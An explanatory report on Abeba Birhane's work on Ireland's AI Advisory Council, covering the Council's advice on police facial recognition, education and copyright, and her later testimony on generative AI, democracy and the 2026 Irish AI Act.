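# Abeba Birhane and Ireland's AI Advisory Council

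## What was the AI Advisory Council, and how did Birhane come to sit on it?

Abeba Birhane is a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who audits artificial intelligence (AI) models and the datasets used to train them. In January 2024 the Irish government appointed her to its new AI Advisory Council, a group of unpaid experts whose job was to give it independent advice on AI policy. She was no longer a member by June 2026. While on the Council she founded a research group at Trinity, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), which makes its own submissions, separate from the Council's advice. Birhane also speaks and signs statements in her own name, and a Council paper is not evidence of her personal views.

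Birhane took her doctorate at University College Dublin in 2022. She became known for auditing large image datasets, examining what they contained and how they had been collected and labelled. The best-known case is 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Science Foundation Ireland, in *Abeba Birhane appointed to UN's new AI Advisory Body* (2023), reported that she had found racist and misogynistic labels in such datasets, and credited one of her papers directly with the withdrawal of the MIT dataset. TIME magazine put her on its 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. That October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named her to a new advisory body that was to recommend, by the summer of 2024, how countries should govern AI together. At the time she worked at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser,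 and was an adjunct assistant professor at Trinity's School of Computer Science and Statistics. The AIAL came later. The government's notes on the Council's first members do not mention it, but the Government of Ireland's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*, which dates from after November 2024, describes Birhane as its founder and leader.

Much of the Irish argument about AI in these years concerned the EU AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024 that sets common rules for developing, selling and using AI systems across the EU. The Act regulates AI according to risk. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, and other provisions put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or access to public benefits. Each member state must name authorities to enforce the Act and a single point of contact. Ireland's point of contact is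 the AI Office of Ireland, a statutory body dating from 2026. When the government was planning its Council in October 2023, the EU institutions were still negotiating the text.

### From a national strategy to a first meeting

The idea for the Council came from Ireland's first national AI strategy, "AI – Here for Good", which the government agreed in June 2021 and launched in July. The strategy's first strand aims for strong public trust in AI. Patricia Scanlon, a speech-recognition specialist and company founder, had represented the strategy publicly since becoming Ireland's AI Ambassador in 2022. A progress report in the summer of 2023 signalled that a council would follow, and in August Dara Calleary, the Minister of State (a junior minister) responsible for digital policy, invited applications. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Government to set up advisory council on AI*, Calleary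 expected the council to help the government understand AI's risks and identify its opportunities.

The Department of Enterprise's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023) asked applicants to send a one-page CV and a letter of no more than 600 words by 4 September. The department wanted people from academia, business, law, security, the social sciences, economics and civil society. Applicants did not have to be Irish or live in Ireland, but they had to show that they had worked in Ireland's policy context. Calleary would make the appointments, aiming for a range of expertise and gender balance.

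On 12 October 2023, Calleary told the Dáil, the lower house of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, that several hundred people had put their names forward and that officials were still working through them (Oireachtas, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The department had expected a council of seven to nine members, including the chair. Calleary appointed 14, seven women and seven men, with Scanlon as chair.

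The council first met in January 2024. The Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government* gives a short biography of each member, and Birhane's covers her Mozilla and Trinity posts, her research on human behaviour, social systems and responsible AI, and her seat on the UN body. Guterres had announced her UN appointment in late October, about two weeks after Calleary's answer in the Dáil, so it may well have been fresh in officials' minds when they drew up the final list. The department gave no reasons for choosing one applicant over another, so whether the appointment made any difference is guesswork.

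### What the Council could and could not do

The Council was to answer specific government requests for guidance on emerging issues in AI, and to draw up a programme of advice on matters its members thought pressing. It was also to talk to the public, through interviews and events, with the aim of "demystifying and promoting trustworthy, ethical and person-centred AI".

Under that last phrase, the independent advisers were also expected to do some promoting. At the first meeting, Calleary said that he wanted Ireland to become a leading country in using AI for the benefit of its people, and he called the Council an "agile sounding board". A year later, the Department of Enterprise was still describing the Council's public work as a way to build confidence in the use of trustworthy AI. A generous reading is that AI that deserves trust is worth promoting, and somebody has to say which systems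 those are. Still, the remit was based on the assumption that Ireland would adopt AI widely and that the public needed reassurance about it. This was not an obvious fit for Birhane, whose best-known work led to the withdrawal of a dataset.

In the work it chose for itself, the Council also had to take account of government policies already under way and avoid duplicating them. The department's call lists the national AI strategy, the national digital strategy, the enterprise white paper and the plan for digital public services. This requirement did not forbid criticism of those policies, but it steered members towards questions the government had not yet answered.

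Council members served an initial term of two years and met formally at least three times a year. The department estimated that the work would take each member five to 15 days a year. Members were unpaid, but the department refunded travel within Europe. It also supplied a secretariat, though the Council wrote its own papers. Under the chair's guidance, two or more members could form a sub-group to prepare a paper, or commission one from outsiders, for the full Council to consider. The finished advice went to the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment, or to an individual minister who had asked for it. The committee's role suggests that the government treated AI policy as part of economic policy.

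Members took part as private individuals and did not represent their employers or any organisation they belonged to. Calleary told the Dáil that the Council would be "a mechanism for expert advice" and would not be a consultative or representative forum. A trade unionist sat on the Council because of what he personally knew about work and automation, and did not have to report to anyone, whereas on a representative body he would sit for workers and be accountable to them. Birhane likewise did not speak there for Mozilla, Trinity or, once it existed, the AIAL.

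The Council could only advise. It was based on a government strategy and a minister's appointments, not on a statute. Nothing in the department's call allowed it to inspect an AI system, demand documents from a company or public body, or delay a policy, and no minister had a duty to follow its advice or even reply. The department described it as supplementing ordinary policymaking, not replacing it. When the Council sent in advice on AI-generated intimate images in January 2026, Niamh Smyth, the junior minister then responsible, thanked its members and promised to "carefully consider" their recommendations, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Smyth welcomes advice from AI Advisory Council*. She was not obliged to take any further action.

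### Who sat on it

The government changed the membership once, in November 2024, after a further call for applicants. The later list omits the economist Stephen Kinsella and the technology executive Seán Mullaney, and adds Sean Blanchfield and Luca Marchesotti, who both run AI companies, and Jonathan Ruane, a lecturer at MIT. The table sorts the members by main occupation.

| Main occupation | January 2024 | After November 2024 |
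|---|---|---|
| Academics | 6: Ahern, Birhane, Kinsella, Leavy, O'Sullivan, Smeaton | 6: Ahern, Birhane, Leavy, O'Sullivan, Ruane, Smeaton |
| Company employees and partners | 4: Mullaney (Algolia), Redmond (OpenAI), Riordan (Primark), Rubel (Amazon Web Services) | 3: Redmond (OpenAI), Riordan (EY), Rubel (Amazon Web Services) |
| Company founders and chief executives | 2: Murphy, Scanlon | 4: Blanchfield, Marchesotti, Murphy, Scanlon |
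| Lawyers at law firms | 1: Scannell | 1: Scannell |
| Trade unionists | 1: Harbor | 1: Harbor |
| Total | 14 | 15 |

Some of these placings are debatable. Birhane counts here as an academic, but in January 2024 her Trinity post was adjunct and the department listed her Mozilla role first. Emma Redmond of OpenAI is a lawyer, and Deirdre Ahern is a professor of law. Bernard Harbor had already left his job as head of communications at the trade union Fórsa. However they are sorted, the balance shifted slightly towards business, from six of 14 members to seven of 15. If Barry Scannell, who advises on AI law at the firm William Fry, is also counted as business, the share rises to half of the first Council and just over half of the second. Civil society, one of the seven fields in the original call, was the least represented, with only Harbor, who also sat on the board of the think tank TASC,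 and Birhane, through Mozilla.

Two members worked for companies with a direct stake in how governments regulate AI. Redmond was associate general counsel and head of EU privacy and data protection at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By the time of the later list, she was also head of OpenAI Ireland. Sasha Rubel was head of public policy for AI and machine learning in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. Both were on the Council from the start and kept their seats after the November 2024 changes.

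The rule that members serve as private individuals formally applies to those from industry too. There is also a fair case for including them, since they know how companies build and sell these systems and most professors do not. But the government had other ways of hearing from industry. The department's call lists several, including an Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum and the meetings between officials and companies that fall under the Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015. It presented the Council as something different, an "additional independent resource". Requiring members to speak only for themselves does little about the interests they bring, particularly if their day job is public policy on AI, and the call makes no provision for conflicts of interest.

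### A two-year term and an unclear ending

The term began in January 2024 and was due to end in January 2026. The department had committed to clarifying the Council's future before then. If a member left early, the minister could decide whether to appoint a replacement.

As the date approached, the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, an Oireachtas committee formed in 2025, went further than supporting an extension. Its first interim report, published that December, recommended that the government make the Council permanent, fund it and have it broadly represent society, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*. Funding would have ended a model in which members gave up to 15 days a year unpaid and could commission outside papers with no stated budget. Making the Council represent society would have created the kind of body that Calleary told the Dáil in 2023 he was not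 creating. No government decision on the recommendation has come to light.

The Council kept working after its two years were up. Its advice on intimate images reached Smyth in January 2026, and the department then described the Council in the present tense as an active body. The department did not name any members, so this does not show whether Birhane was still on the Council.

The earliest dated statement that she had left is from 5 June 2026, when the ADAPT Centre's *Trinity College Dublin & ADAPT's Dr Abeba Birhane Elected* (2026) announced her election to an EU forum that advises on the AI Act and mentioned that she had "previously served" on both the UN body and Ireland's AI Advisory Council. Birhane belongs to ADAPT, a research centre, so it was well placed to know. Later that summer, in the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na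 hÉireann Board*, the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, named the first board of the AI Office of Ireland and described two of its members, Ahern and the computer scientist Alan Smeaton, as "former members" of the Council. Burke did not say when or why their membership had ended either.

Other official pages suggest the opposite. The Department of Enterprise's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* still includes Birhane, as does the Government of Ireland's version of the list. The Department of Enterprise's *Digital and AI Strategy* refers to the government's newer digital strategy, which runs to 2030, yet describes the Council as if it were still sitting with Scanlon as chair. But these pages are undated, and departments are often slow to update their websites, so ADAPT's dated announcement is better evidence.

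The most likely explanation is that Birhane's term expired, since three people from the original intake had become former members within months of the date their term was due to end. This is an inference, as no announcement of her departure or parliamentary answer from 2026 on the Council's term has come to light. The date and reason are therefore unknown, but nothing in the documents suggests that she resigned.

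## What did the Council advise, and what was Birhane's part in it?

The Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* lists five pieces of advice from the Council. The first, from June 2024, concerns police use of facial recognition technology (FRT), which identifies or verifies people by comparing images of their faces. In February 2025 the Council published a general report to government and separate papers on education and the creative sector. It published advice on intimate images in January 2026. Birhane belonged to the groups that drafted the FRT and education papers, and she declined to endorse the creative-sector paper in full.

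### The general report of February 2025

The AI Advisory Council called its general report *Helping to Shape Ireland's AI Future*. Morris (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council provides recommendations to Irish Government*, dates it to 21 February. The report covers six areas, and in most of them the Council sought ways for Ireland to use and build more AI sooner.

On skills and work, the Council's main proposal was an "AI Observatory", a public source of real-time data on jobs, skills, investment and public attitudes. The members thought it very likely that AI would change the structure of work, but they did not know how it would affect incomes or the total demand for labour. They warned that low unemployment could hide early signs of change.

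For AI businesses, the Council wanted stronger incentives for investors, faster funding decisions and a start-up campus. It also wanted Ireland to speed up its regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. A new Irish AI office would coordinate policy across departments. The members justified these measures by arguing that Ireland could lead in applied AI, but that its past success with multinationals did not guarantee future success.

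In education, the Council recommended national guidelines on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), training for teachers, and free, private tools for every teacher and student. Schools and colleges were already using the technology without common rules, and some could not afford it.

The fourth area was data sovereignty and infrastructure. The Council proposed an "AI Energy Council" to add clean power and grid capacity faster, because a strained grid had halted the expansion of data centres. It also suggested opening up public data, including media archives and healthcare data, and changing EU rules so that AI firms based in Ireland or the EU, or doing significant research there, could get preferential access. The members considered such data essential to a home-grown AI industry. They said that privacy had to be preserved, but gave very little detail on how,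 given how sensitive health data is.

The advice on the last two areas condenses the separate papers on FRT and the creative sector. On FRT, the Council strongly recommended independent tests before the police bought or used any system, because errors and bias could damage people's rights. On the creative sector, it asked the government to consider whether copyright law was adequate for AI systems that learn from artists' work and then compete with it.

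Most of the Council's proposals for faster adoption are things to build or fund, but its protective advice is often softer. For instance, it asks the government to "consider" a law against deepfakes. The FRT tests are a firmer safeguard. The report names no authors and records no dissent, so it shows what the Council agreed to publish but not what Birhane argued for.

### Facial recognition and false matches

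The FRT paper responded to a live political question. In December 2023 the government published a draft bill to let An Garda Síochána, the national police, use the technology. The Joint Committee on Justice's *Report on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of the General Scheme of the Garda Síochána* (2024) describes the bill's terms. Gardaí (police officers) could search only recorded images that they already held lawfully, and only for listed serious offences, with a chief superintendent's written approval. The Garda Commissioner, Drew Harris, told the committee that the police did not intend to run images against a database. But the draft allowed them to, and the committee asked for clearer wording.

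A sub-group of six AI Advisory Council members, chaired by Deirdre Ahern, produced *FRT Use by An Garda Síochána* (2024), and the full Council approved it. Birhane served on the sub-group with Patricia Scanlon, Susan Leavy, Ronan Murphy and Barry Scannell. They considered two main uses of facial recognition technology (FRT), investigating suspects and finding missing people, and accepted that it could save police time in both, but they worried most about errors.

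Face-matching software turns each face into a set of measurements and scores how similar two sets are. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system reports a match. A false negative occurs when it fails to match two photos of the same person, and a false positive when it matches photos of two different people. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but produces more false negatives. At a passport kiosk, the system compares a cooperative, well-lit traveller only with that traveller's own photo. In an investigation, it may compare one face with those of thousands of strangers, and each comparison could produce a false positive.

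The police had cited an accuracy of 99% for an algorithm called cloudwalk_mt_007, based on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To show how many people such an algorithm could still wrongly match, the Council applied its false match rates to Croke Park, a Dublin stadium that holds 82,300 people. The results, shown in the table, are illustrative and assume that police compare one photo with a full stadium in which everybody belongs to the group in question.

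| Group filling the stadium | False match rate | Calculation | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| European men aged 20 to 35 | 0.00012 | 82,300 × 0.00012 | About 10 |
| West African women | 0.00710 | 82,300 × 0.00710 | About 584 |

Even in the second row, the system correctly rejects 99.29% of the wrong people, so the 99% claim can be accurate even though police would still have 584 innocent women to rule out. If the woman they wanted was in the stadium and the software found her, she would be one of 585 matches.

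The comparison between the two groups is not entirely fair, because the Council left out the women's age. According to the Joint Committee on Justice, the 0.71% rate was the algorithm's worst result and applied to West African women aged 65 to 99. The Council compared them with young men, so the roughly sixtyfold gap reflects age as well as sex and origin. However, NIST used good-quality images such as mugshots and visa photos, and the Council expected worse results from CCTV and body cameras. The stadium figures illustrate the problem well, but they can't be used to predict how often gardaí would get it wrong.

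The police answered that a trained officer would check every match, and the justice committee heard evidence that FRT works best combined with human judgement. The Council did not think such checks were enough, because a computer's suggestion may sway the officers who see it. It referred to studies on this point but did not name them. The argument is still plausible, since the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, and people also find such faces hard to tell apart.

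The Council advised against buying or deploying FRT until independent evaluators had tested it, with satisfactory results, in conditions relevant to Irish policing. An Irish group of AI experts would assess the testing methods. If the government did go ahead, the Council wanted:

- primary legislation setting out the legal basis, the permitted uses and the databases of images that police could search
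- an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before police bought or deployed a system
- approval by suitably trained judges, where the draft bill relied on a senior garda
- purchasing rules specific to FRT, with independent reports on bias and openness about training data
- regular independent audits, and a way for people to complain and go to court.

The Council called a slow drift towards untargeted mass surveillance "a legitimate concern", but it did not propose banning any use or treat live and retrospective identification separately. The headline of The Irish Times' *AI advisory group warns of potential for mass surveillance* (2025), published that January, came from a single sentence in the paper. The Council's position was closer to advising against deployment for now. Its general report a month later kept the call for tests before purchase but left out the sentence advising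 against deployment.

### Birhane's own case against police facial recognition

Birhane had opposed police FRT before she joined the Council. In 2022, she and Barry O'Sullivan, another future Council member, signed *Garda use of facial recognition technologies unnecessary and disproportionate* (Farries, Bracken-Roche and colleagues, 2022), a letter asking the justice minister for "a full moratorium". In October 2023, she called such systems racially biased and "inherently flawed" (The Journal, *Trinity professor warns of racial bias in police facial tracking*).

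She set out a fuller case in January 2024, the month the Council first met. Birhane and Farries (2024), in *Briefing for the General Scheme of the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices)*, cited a survey of police FRT in Wales by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Police there had scanned more than 508,000 faces, wrongly identified over 3,000 people and made three arrests. The briefing gives an inaccuracy of over 88%, which must be a share of the matches, since 3,000 is about 0.6% of the faces scanned. As in the Croke Park example, most alerts were wrong even though the error rate per face was low.

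When Birhane gave oral evidence to the justice committee that February, she also described six known wrongful arrests in the United States, all of black people. She told members that in her own research, computer vision models had labelled black people as criminals or suspicious persons much more often, according to JOE.ie. That research is weaker evidence against Garda FRT than the NIST results, which measure face matching directly. The models she described sort pictures into categories, whereas police software compares one face with another, though a bias in one makes a bias in the other more likely.

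In the briefing, Birhane and Farries asked for public consultation, minimum accuracy thresholds checked by independent auditors, and a rule against searching with poor images, but not for an outright ban. They said the police should not use a system at all if auditors could not examine its training data or model. This condition goes further than the Council's request for transparency and could rule out any vendor that keeps its model secret.

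In March 2024 Birhane challenged the 99% claim in an article for The Irish Times, *We're headed for big problems if gardaí get facial recognition technology* (2024). She accused the Garda's chief information officer, Andrew O'Sullivan, of having "cherry-picked" the best of hundreds of algorithms. She pointed out that NIST had tested that algorithm on clean images, and that even then it performed worst on West African women. Three months later the Council made much the same argument about the same algorithm and the same group. Birhane was one of six people in the sub-group, so she probably contributed to that passage. But the figures were already public, and the justice committee had called for judicial approval and yearly audits in February, so any of the other five could have raised these points.

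Birhane also seems unlikely to have written the line in the Council's conclusion that no independent study had evaluated FRT in real-world conditions with uses such as CCTV. Her briefing with Farries cites an independent report that found 81% of the "suspects" flagged by the Metropolitan Police's system in London were innocent.

A more basic difference from the Council's paper is that Birhane's article argued that FRT threatens fundamental rights "accurate or not", so she would have reason to oppose even a system that passed every test. For the Council, good test results would remove the main obstacle, though the legal conditions would remain. Birhane was willing to help produce the Council's paper, but that does not show she had given up her stronger position.

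### Education, and a dissent on the creative sector

Alan Smeaton chaired the group that drafted the Council's *AI and Education* (2025), and Birhane was again one of its six members. Besides making the recommendations that went into the general report, the group concluded that tools for detecting AI-written homework "do not and will not work", so teachers would do better to build critical thinking about AI into their lessons. The group did not want companies to train models on classroom data. It also warned that generative AI might not last, and wanted schools to use it only where the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. This scepticism fits Birhane's outlook, but the paper does not attribute passages to individual members.

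Birhane had no part in drafting the AI Advisory Council's *The Impact of AI on Ireland's Creative Sector* (2025). Scannell chaired the drafting group, whose members were Ahern, Murphy, Bernard Harbor and Emma Redmond of OpenAI. They proposed replacing Irish copyright in computer-generated works with a weaker right, lasting perhaps five years, to protect the investment behind AI output. They also favoured collective licensing, in which one body licenses the work of all creators who have not opted out and shares the fees among them. Their other proposals included extending a basic income scheme to artists who lose work to AI, offering grants to help artists adopt AI tools, and creating a legal right against digital cloning of a person's voice or image.

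The Council's members support the paper with one exception, according to its final paragraph. Birhane agrees with several of its points but "does not endorse it in full". The paper gives no reason. She may have objected to the new right for AI output, to the opt-out, which the drafters admitted could disadvantage smaller creators, or to something else. The evidence doesn't support the guess that she objected to OpenAI's place in the drafting group.

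This exception is the clearest record of Birhane's own position in the Council's work. It also shows that a member could have a reservation put on record. The FRT paper contains none, so she was probably content for it to be published, though this is only weak evidence. The general report repeats the main advice on the creative sector as the view of "the Council", without mentioning her exception.

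### The June 2025 hearing

Council members explained their advice to the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 24 June 2025. Ahern argued that Ireland's competitiveness depended on a well-resourced AI Office and a dedicated sandbox, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Deirdre Ahern appearance at Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI*. Start-ups in particular could use the sandbox to get advice on complying with the EU AI Act and find problems, such as discriminatory decisions, before a product reached the public. She also wanted the EU to revisit its Copyright Directive because companies were training language models on creative work.

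Much of the session was about jobs and energy, according to The Irish Times' *AI involves ‘arms race betweeen nations’ with ‘no easy option for Ireland’* (2025). Sean Blanchfield, who runs the AI company Jentic, told the committee that AI had largely replaced entry-level programming jobs at leading companies. He spoke from experience in his industry, without the kind of data the Council wanted an observatory to collect. He also thought Ireland had reached its limit for data centres powered by fossil fuels and would need far more renewable energy to host AI. Scanlon said she was "not an AI advocate at all costs", but feared that Ireland and Europe would come to depend on American or Chinese systems.

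Neither account mentions Birhane. She gave evidence to the same committee in her own right in February 2026.

### What the government did with the advice

Nine months after the general report came out, Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, wrote in eolas Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence report* (2025) that the report was "currently being considered". The government has since created an AI Office, but the EU AI Act required Ireland to have a single point of contact anyway, so it is hard to say how much the Council's advice contributed. The chair of parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence also called in The Journal for an observatory, as an independent agency.

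In January 2026 the Council gave Smyth more specific advice. It considered Irish law strong enough to deal with people who share AI-generated intimate images without consent, and asked for an EU-wide ban on generating them, under Article 5 of the AI Act. According to the Department of Enterprise, the Council also proposed a public information campaign.

The government pressed ahead with a new bill on FRT in 2025. Under the bill, the police would draft a code of practice and a High Court judge would monitor their use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Irish government backs bill on police use of biometric recognition*. The Council had preferred secondary legislation to a code, and had wanted judges to approve deployments. The bill left live identification for separate legislation. By June 2026 it was before the Seanad, the upper house, where it faced criticism from the legal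 scholar Róisín Á Costello and Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. It is unclear whether anyone had carried out the independent tests that the Council wanted first.

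## What has she argued in Irish debates on AI?

Birhane's case against police FRT concerned one public body's use of one technology. In February 2026 she made a much broader argument to the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, at a session on truth and democracy. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *AI-produced material online threatens to ‘erode the foundations of democratic life’* (2026), which introduces her as director of the AIAL and does not mention the Council.

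### Generative AI and democracy

Birhane called generative AI a "social disaster" and a "major threat" to truth and democratic processes. According to the ADAPT Centre's *Generative AI Poses "Major Threat" to Democracy* (2026), she told committee members that such systems produce convincing content "without any regard for truth or accuracy". Language models like those behind ChatGPT first learn by predicting the next piece of a text, which rewards sentences that look likely whether or not they are true. Dr Culloty of EDMO Ireland, which researches disinformation, made the same point to the committee.

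This describes that basic training accurately. It fits finished products less well, because developers then train models to answer correctly and often connect them to search engines. The models still make mistakes, which usually read as smoothly as correct answers.

Birhane then said that Facebook, Google and ChatGPT now operate at an "infrastructural scale in Ireland", shaping how people communicate and what they can find out. Readers can leave a small website that publishes nonsense, but it is much harder to avoid a search engine or social network that everyone else uses, and a flaw in one of those reaches a large part of the public at once. Yet she argued that the companies keep their algorithms secret and govern themselves in private, "with minimal democratic accountability to the public who depend on them".

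She concluded that Ireland needs "not just regulation, but active enforcement". This follows fairly naturally from the complaint about secrecy. If outsiders cannot see into a system, they cannot tell whether its owner is obeying the rules, so a regulator with legal powers has to inspect it.

Her main example was a deepfake, an AI-made video of someone saying something they never said. Days before the October 2025 presidential election, a video on Facebook appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It drew tens of thousands of views before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it. RTÉ reported that its quality surprised experts. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's electoral commission, told an earlier hearing that his staff had spotted such a video and worked with Meta to suspend the account that shared it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos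 from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*.

The episode is good evidence that removal can come too late, because with voting only days away, a correction may never reach everyone who saw the fake. O'Leary's account also suggests that Ireland relies partly on public officials to find these videos. But it is unclear how many hours this one stayed up, so the case does not show how much faster Meta could have acted.

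The video is much weaker evidence about voters. A view count does not show how many people believed it, changed their vote or stayed at home. Connolly won the election, but the video could still have lost her votes, and a similar fake might decide a closer contest. To show that generative AI is already a disaster for democracy, Birhane would need evidence of what voters believed and did, and the press accounts of her testimony contain none.

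The deepfake also doesn't fit well with her starting point. Whoever made it wanted to deceive people, so a model with more regard for accuracy in its answers would not have helped. Stricter enforcement of the EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content would not have helped either, because that duty did not yet apply. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Oireachtas, notes that the EU later agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Hoaxers also have good reason to remove the marks. For a case like Connolly's, active enforcement would mostly have to mean holding Facebook to rules about what it spreads and how quickly it responds.

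### What her laboratory wants from public services

By the time of the hearing, the AIAL had also contributed to Irish policy under its own name. On 10 September 2025, Birhane's colleagues Pandit and Nwachukwu (2025) submitted *Stakeholder Consultation on Revised National Digital and AI Strategy for Ireland* on its behalf, in response to a consultation by the Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's department. Birhane is not a named author.

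The lab's stated purpose shows its general position on AI in public services. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Accountability Lab* lists harms the lab was set up to study, including wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, the use of pupils' data for purposes beyond schooling, and secret agreements that let authorities monitor benefit claims. Trinity concluded from these cases, none of them Irish, that AI systems need transparency, accountability and "robust oversight".

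People who depend on the state are in a weak position when software gets something wrong. Unlike a shopper, who can leave a bad website, someone claiming a benefit has only one office to go to. They may not know that a computer scored their claim, and they can fall behind on rent while appealing. This helps explain why the AI Accountability Lab says both research and regulation should put "the most marginalised and disenfranchised in society" first.

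The lab wants to build this priority into auditing. AI Accountability Lab's *Our Work* describes a project to develop "justice-oriented" audits, which would protect marginalised people and hold to account the organisations that build and use AI. An ordinary audit might report that a benefits system gets 98% of claims right. A justice-oriented audit would presumably also examine whose claims make up the other 2% and what happens to those people.

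Birhane has been most specific about audits in her briefing with Farries on police facial recognition technology (FRT). If welfare or health bodies followed the same rule, they could not use a scoring tool that auditors were unable to examine. This is a reasonable extension of her argument, but she is not on record as applying it to Irish welfare or health services.

Ministers start from the benefits of AI. In its introduction to the strategy that followed the consultation, the Department of Enterprise says AI will give early adopters "significant societal, economic and strategic advantages". When Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, opened the Dáil debate on a new AI bill in June 2026, she credited the technology with speeding up scientific discovery and improving healthcare. But she warned that without proper oversight it can "embed and amplify discrimination", according to The Anglo-Celt's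 *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026).

So the government and the AIAL agree that AI can harm people. They differ more over how much is lost by waiting. If early adopters gain an advantage, every delay for an audit gives up some of it, and ministers have to weigh that loss. One of the lab's stated aims is to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies", so its auditors could well conclude that a public body should not use a system at all.

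The Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* reports that the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), the state's human rights watchdog, told a parliamentary committee it was "extremely concerning" that the government's guidelines on AI for the public service made no reference to the Public Sector Equality and Human Rights Duty. The duty legally requires public bodies to consider discrimination, equality and human rights in their work. It applies whether or not the guidelines mention it, but an official who relies on them could easily overlook it.

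Other bodies have made proposals close to the AIAL's. In December 2025 the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted every public and semi-state body that uses AI in public services to publish a yearly report on the benefits, the drawbacks and any inequalities, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. IHREC called for a mandatory national register of the AI systems that public bodies use in *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026). Claimants could use a register to find out that a system exists, and a yearly report might tell them how well it works. But each body would be reporting on itself, the weakness that independent audits are meant to fix.

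### The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026

The bill Smyth was defending became the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026. The Irish law provides the authorities, powers and penalties needed to enforce the EU AI Act. It adds no duties to those the EU act already places on companies and public bodies in Ireland.

The bill went through quickly. The government published it on 19 June, and Connolly, by then president, signed it on 21 July. The Oireachtas passed no amendments, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The enterprise committee had held four hearings covering an earlier outline of the bill, but it had still not published its report the day before the Dáil debate was due to start. Smyth argued that Ireland had to have its enforcement system in place by the EU's 2 August deadline.

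Ireland has spread enforcement across existing regulators. By September 2025 the government had named 15 authorities, among them the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Workplace Relations Commission. A market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems in its field, can demand a high-risk system's documents, data and source code, and a provider that refuses commits an offence. Under the main procedure, an adjudicator decides on a fine and the High Court must confirm it.

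The AI Office of Ireland coordinates these authorities, helps them find technical expertise and deals with the European Commission. Like the Council, it is also meant to promote AI. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) lists "Drive AI innovation and adoption" among the Office's tasks.

The Act partly addresses Birhane's complaint about closed systems, because it lets regulators look inside them. It does much less for the public. Freedom of information law, for instance, covers the AI Office's records only where they concern general administration. Active enforcement will also be delayed in many of the public services that worry the AIAL, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as access to benefits until 2 December 2027.

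### The dispute over the AI Office's independence

At the February hearing where Birhane spoke, Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats member of the Dáil, asked whether setting up the AI Office inside the Department of Enterprise before making it a separate agency could "influence its later development". Ella Jakubowska of the campaign group European Digital Rights shared the concern. She told members that market surveillance authorities had to be completely independent to do their job, The Irish Times reported.

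IHREC made the most detailed criticism in May, when it told the enterprise committee that the plan left the Office under ministerial and executive control. In its view, this broke the letter and spirit of the EU AI Act, which requires national authorities to act independently and without bias. Liam Herrick, its chief commissioner, said Ireland could build a system that protects people's rights or one that "prioritises speed and industry interests over accountability". Separately, IHREC worried that the wish to attract technology companies would drive policy at the expense of fundamental rights.

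The government maintains that the Office is independent. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, called it a "strong, independent institution" when he published the bill. Lynch and Davis show that the text gives both sides something to point to:

- The Office is independent in performing its functions, but it must take account of government policies that affect its work.
- The minister can direct it in writing to comply with government policy on AI. Both houses of the Oireachtas must receive a copy of any such direction.
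- These directions cannot touch adjudication and fines, the coordination of other authorities, the sharing of information between them or their access to expertise.
- The minister chooses the first board of seven. Later members come through the Public Appointments Service, which recruits for state bodies.
- The minister can remove a board member for a serious conflict of interest, and members must declare any material interest in a matter before them.

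"Ministerial control" is therefore too strong a term for the Act's enforcement rules, since the minister cannot use a direction to interfere with a fine. The power to give directions matters more for the Office's other work, such as promoting innovation, informing people of their rights and advising the government. A minister could lawfully push the Office towards promoting innovation, though not in secret. IHREC was also commenting on an outline of the bill, five weeks before the government published the full text.

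Its legal point still has force. The EU AI Act does not require a national AI office, but it does require each country's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority, and those authorities must be independent. Matheson understood in the summer that the government intended to give the Office that status. The 15 authorities are a bigger obstacle to Jakubowska's demand for complete independence, because they include two government ministers and the Health Service Executive, which runs public hospitals and may well use AI itself.

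Burke also chose a mix of insiders and outsiders for the board. Mary Doyle chairs it, and the other members include Michelle Kearney from his department and Alessandra Sala from the image company Shutterstock, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*. Birhane's former Council colleagues Ahern and Smeaton are members too.

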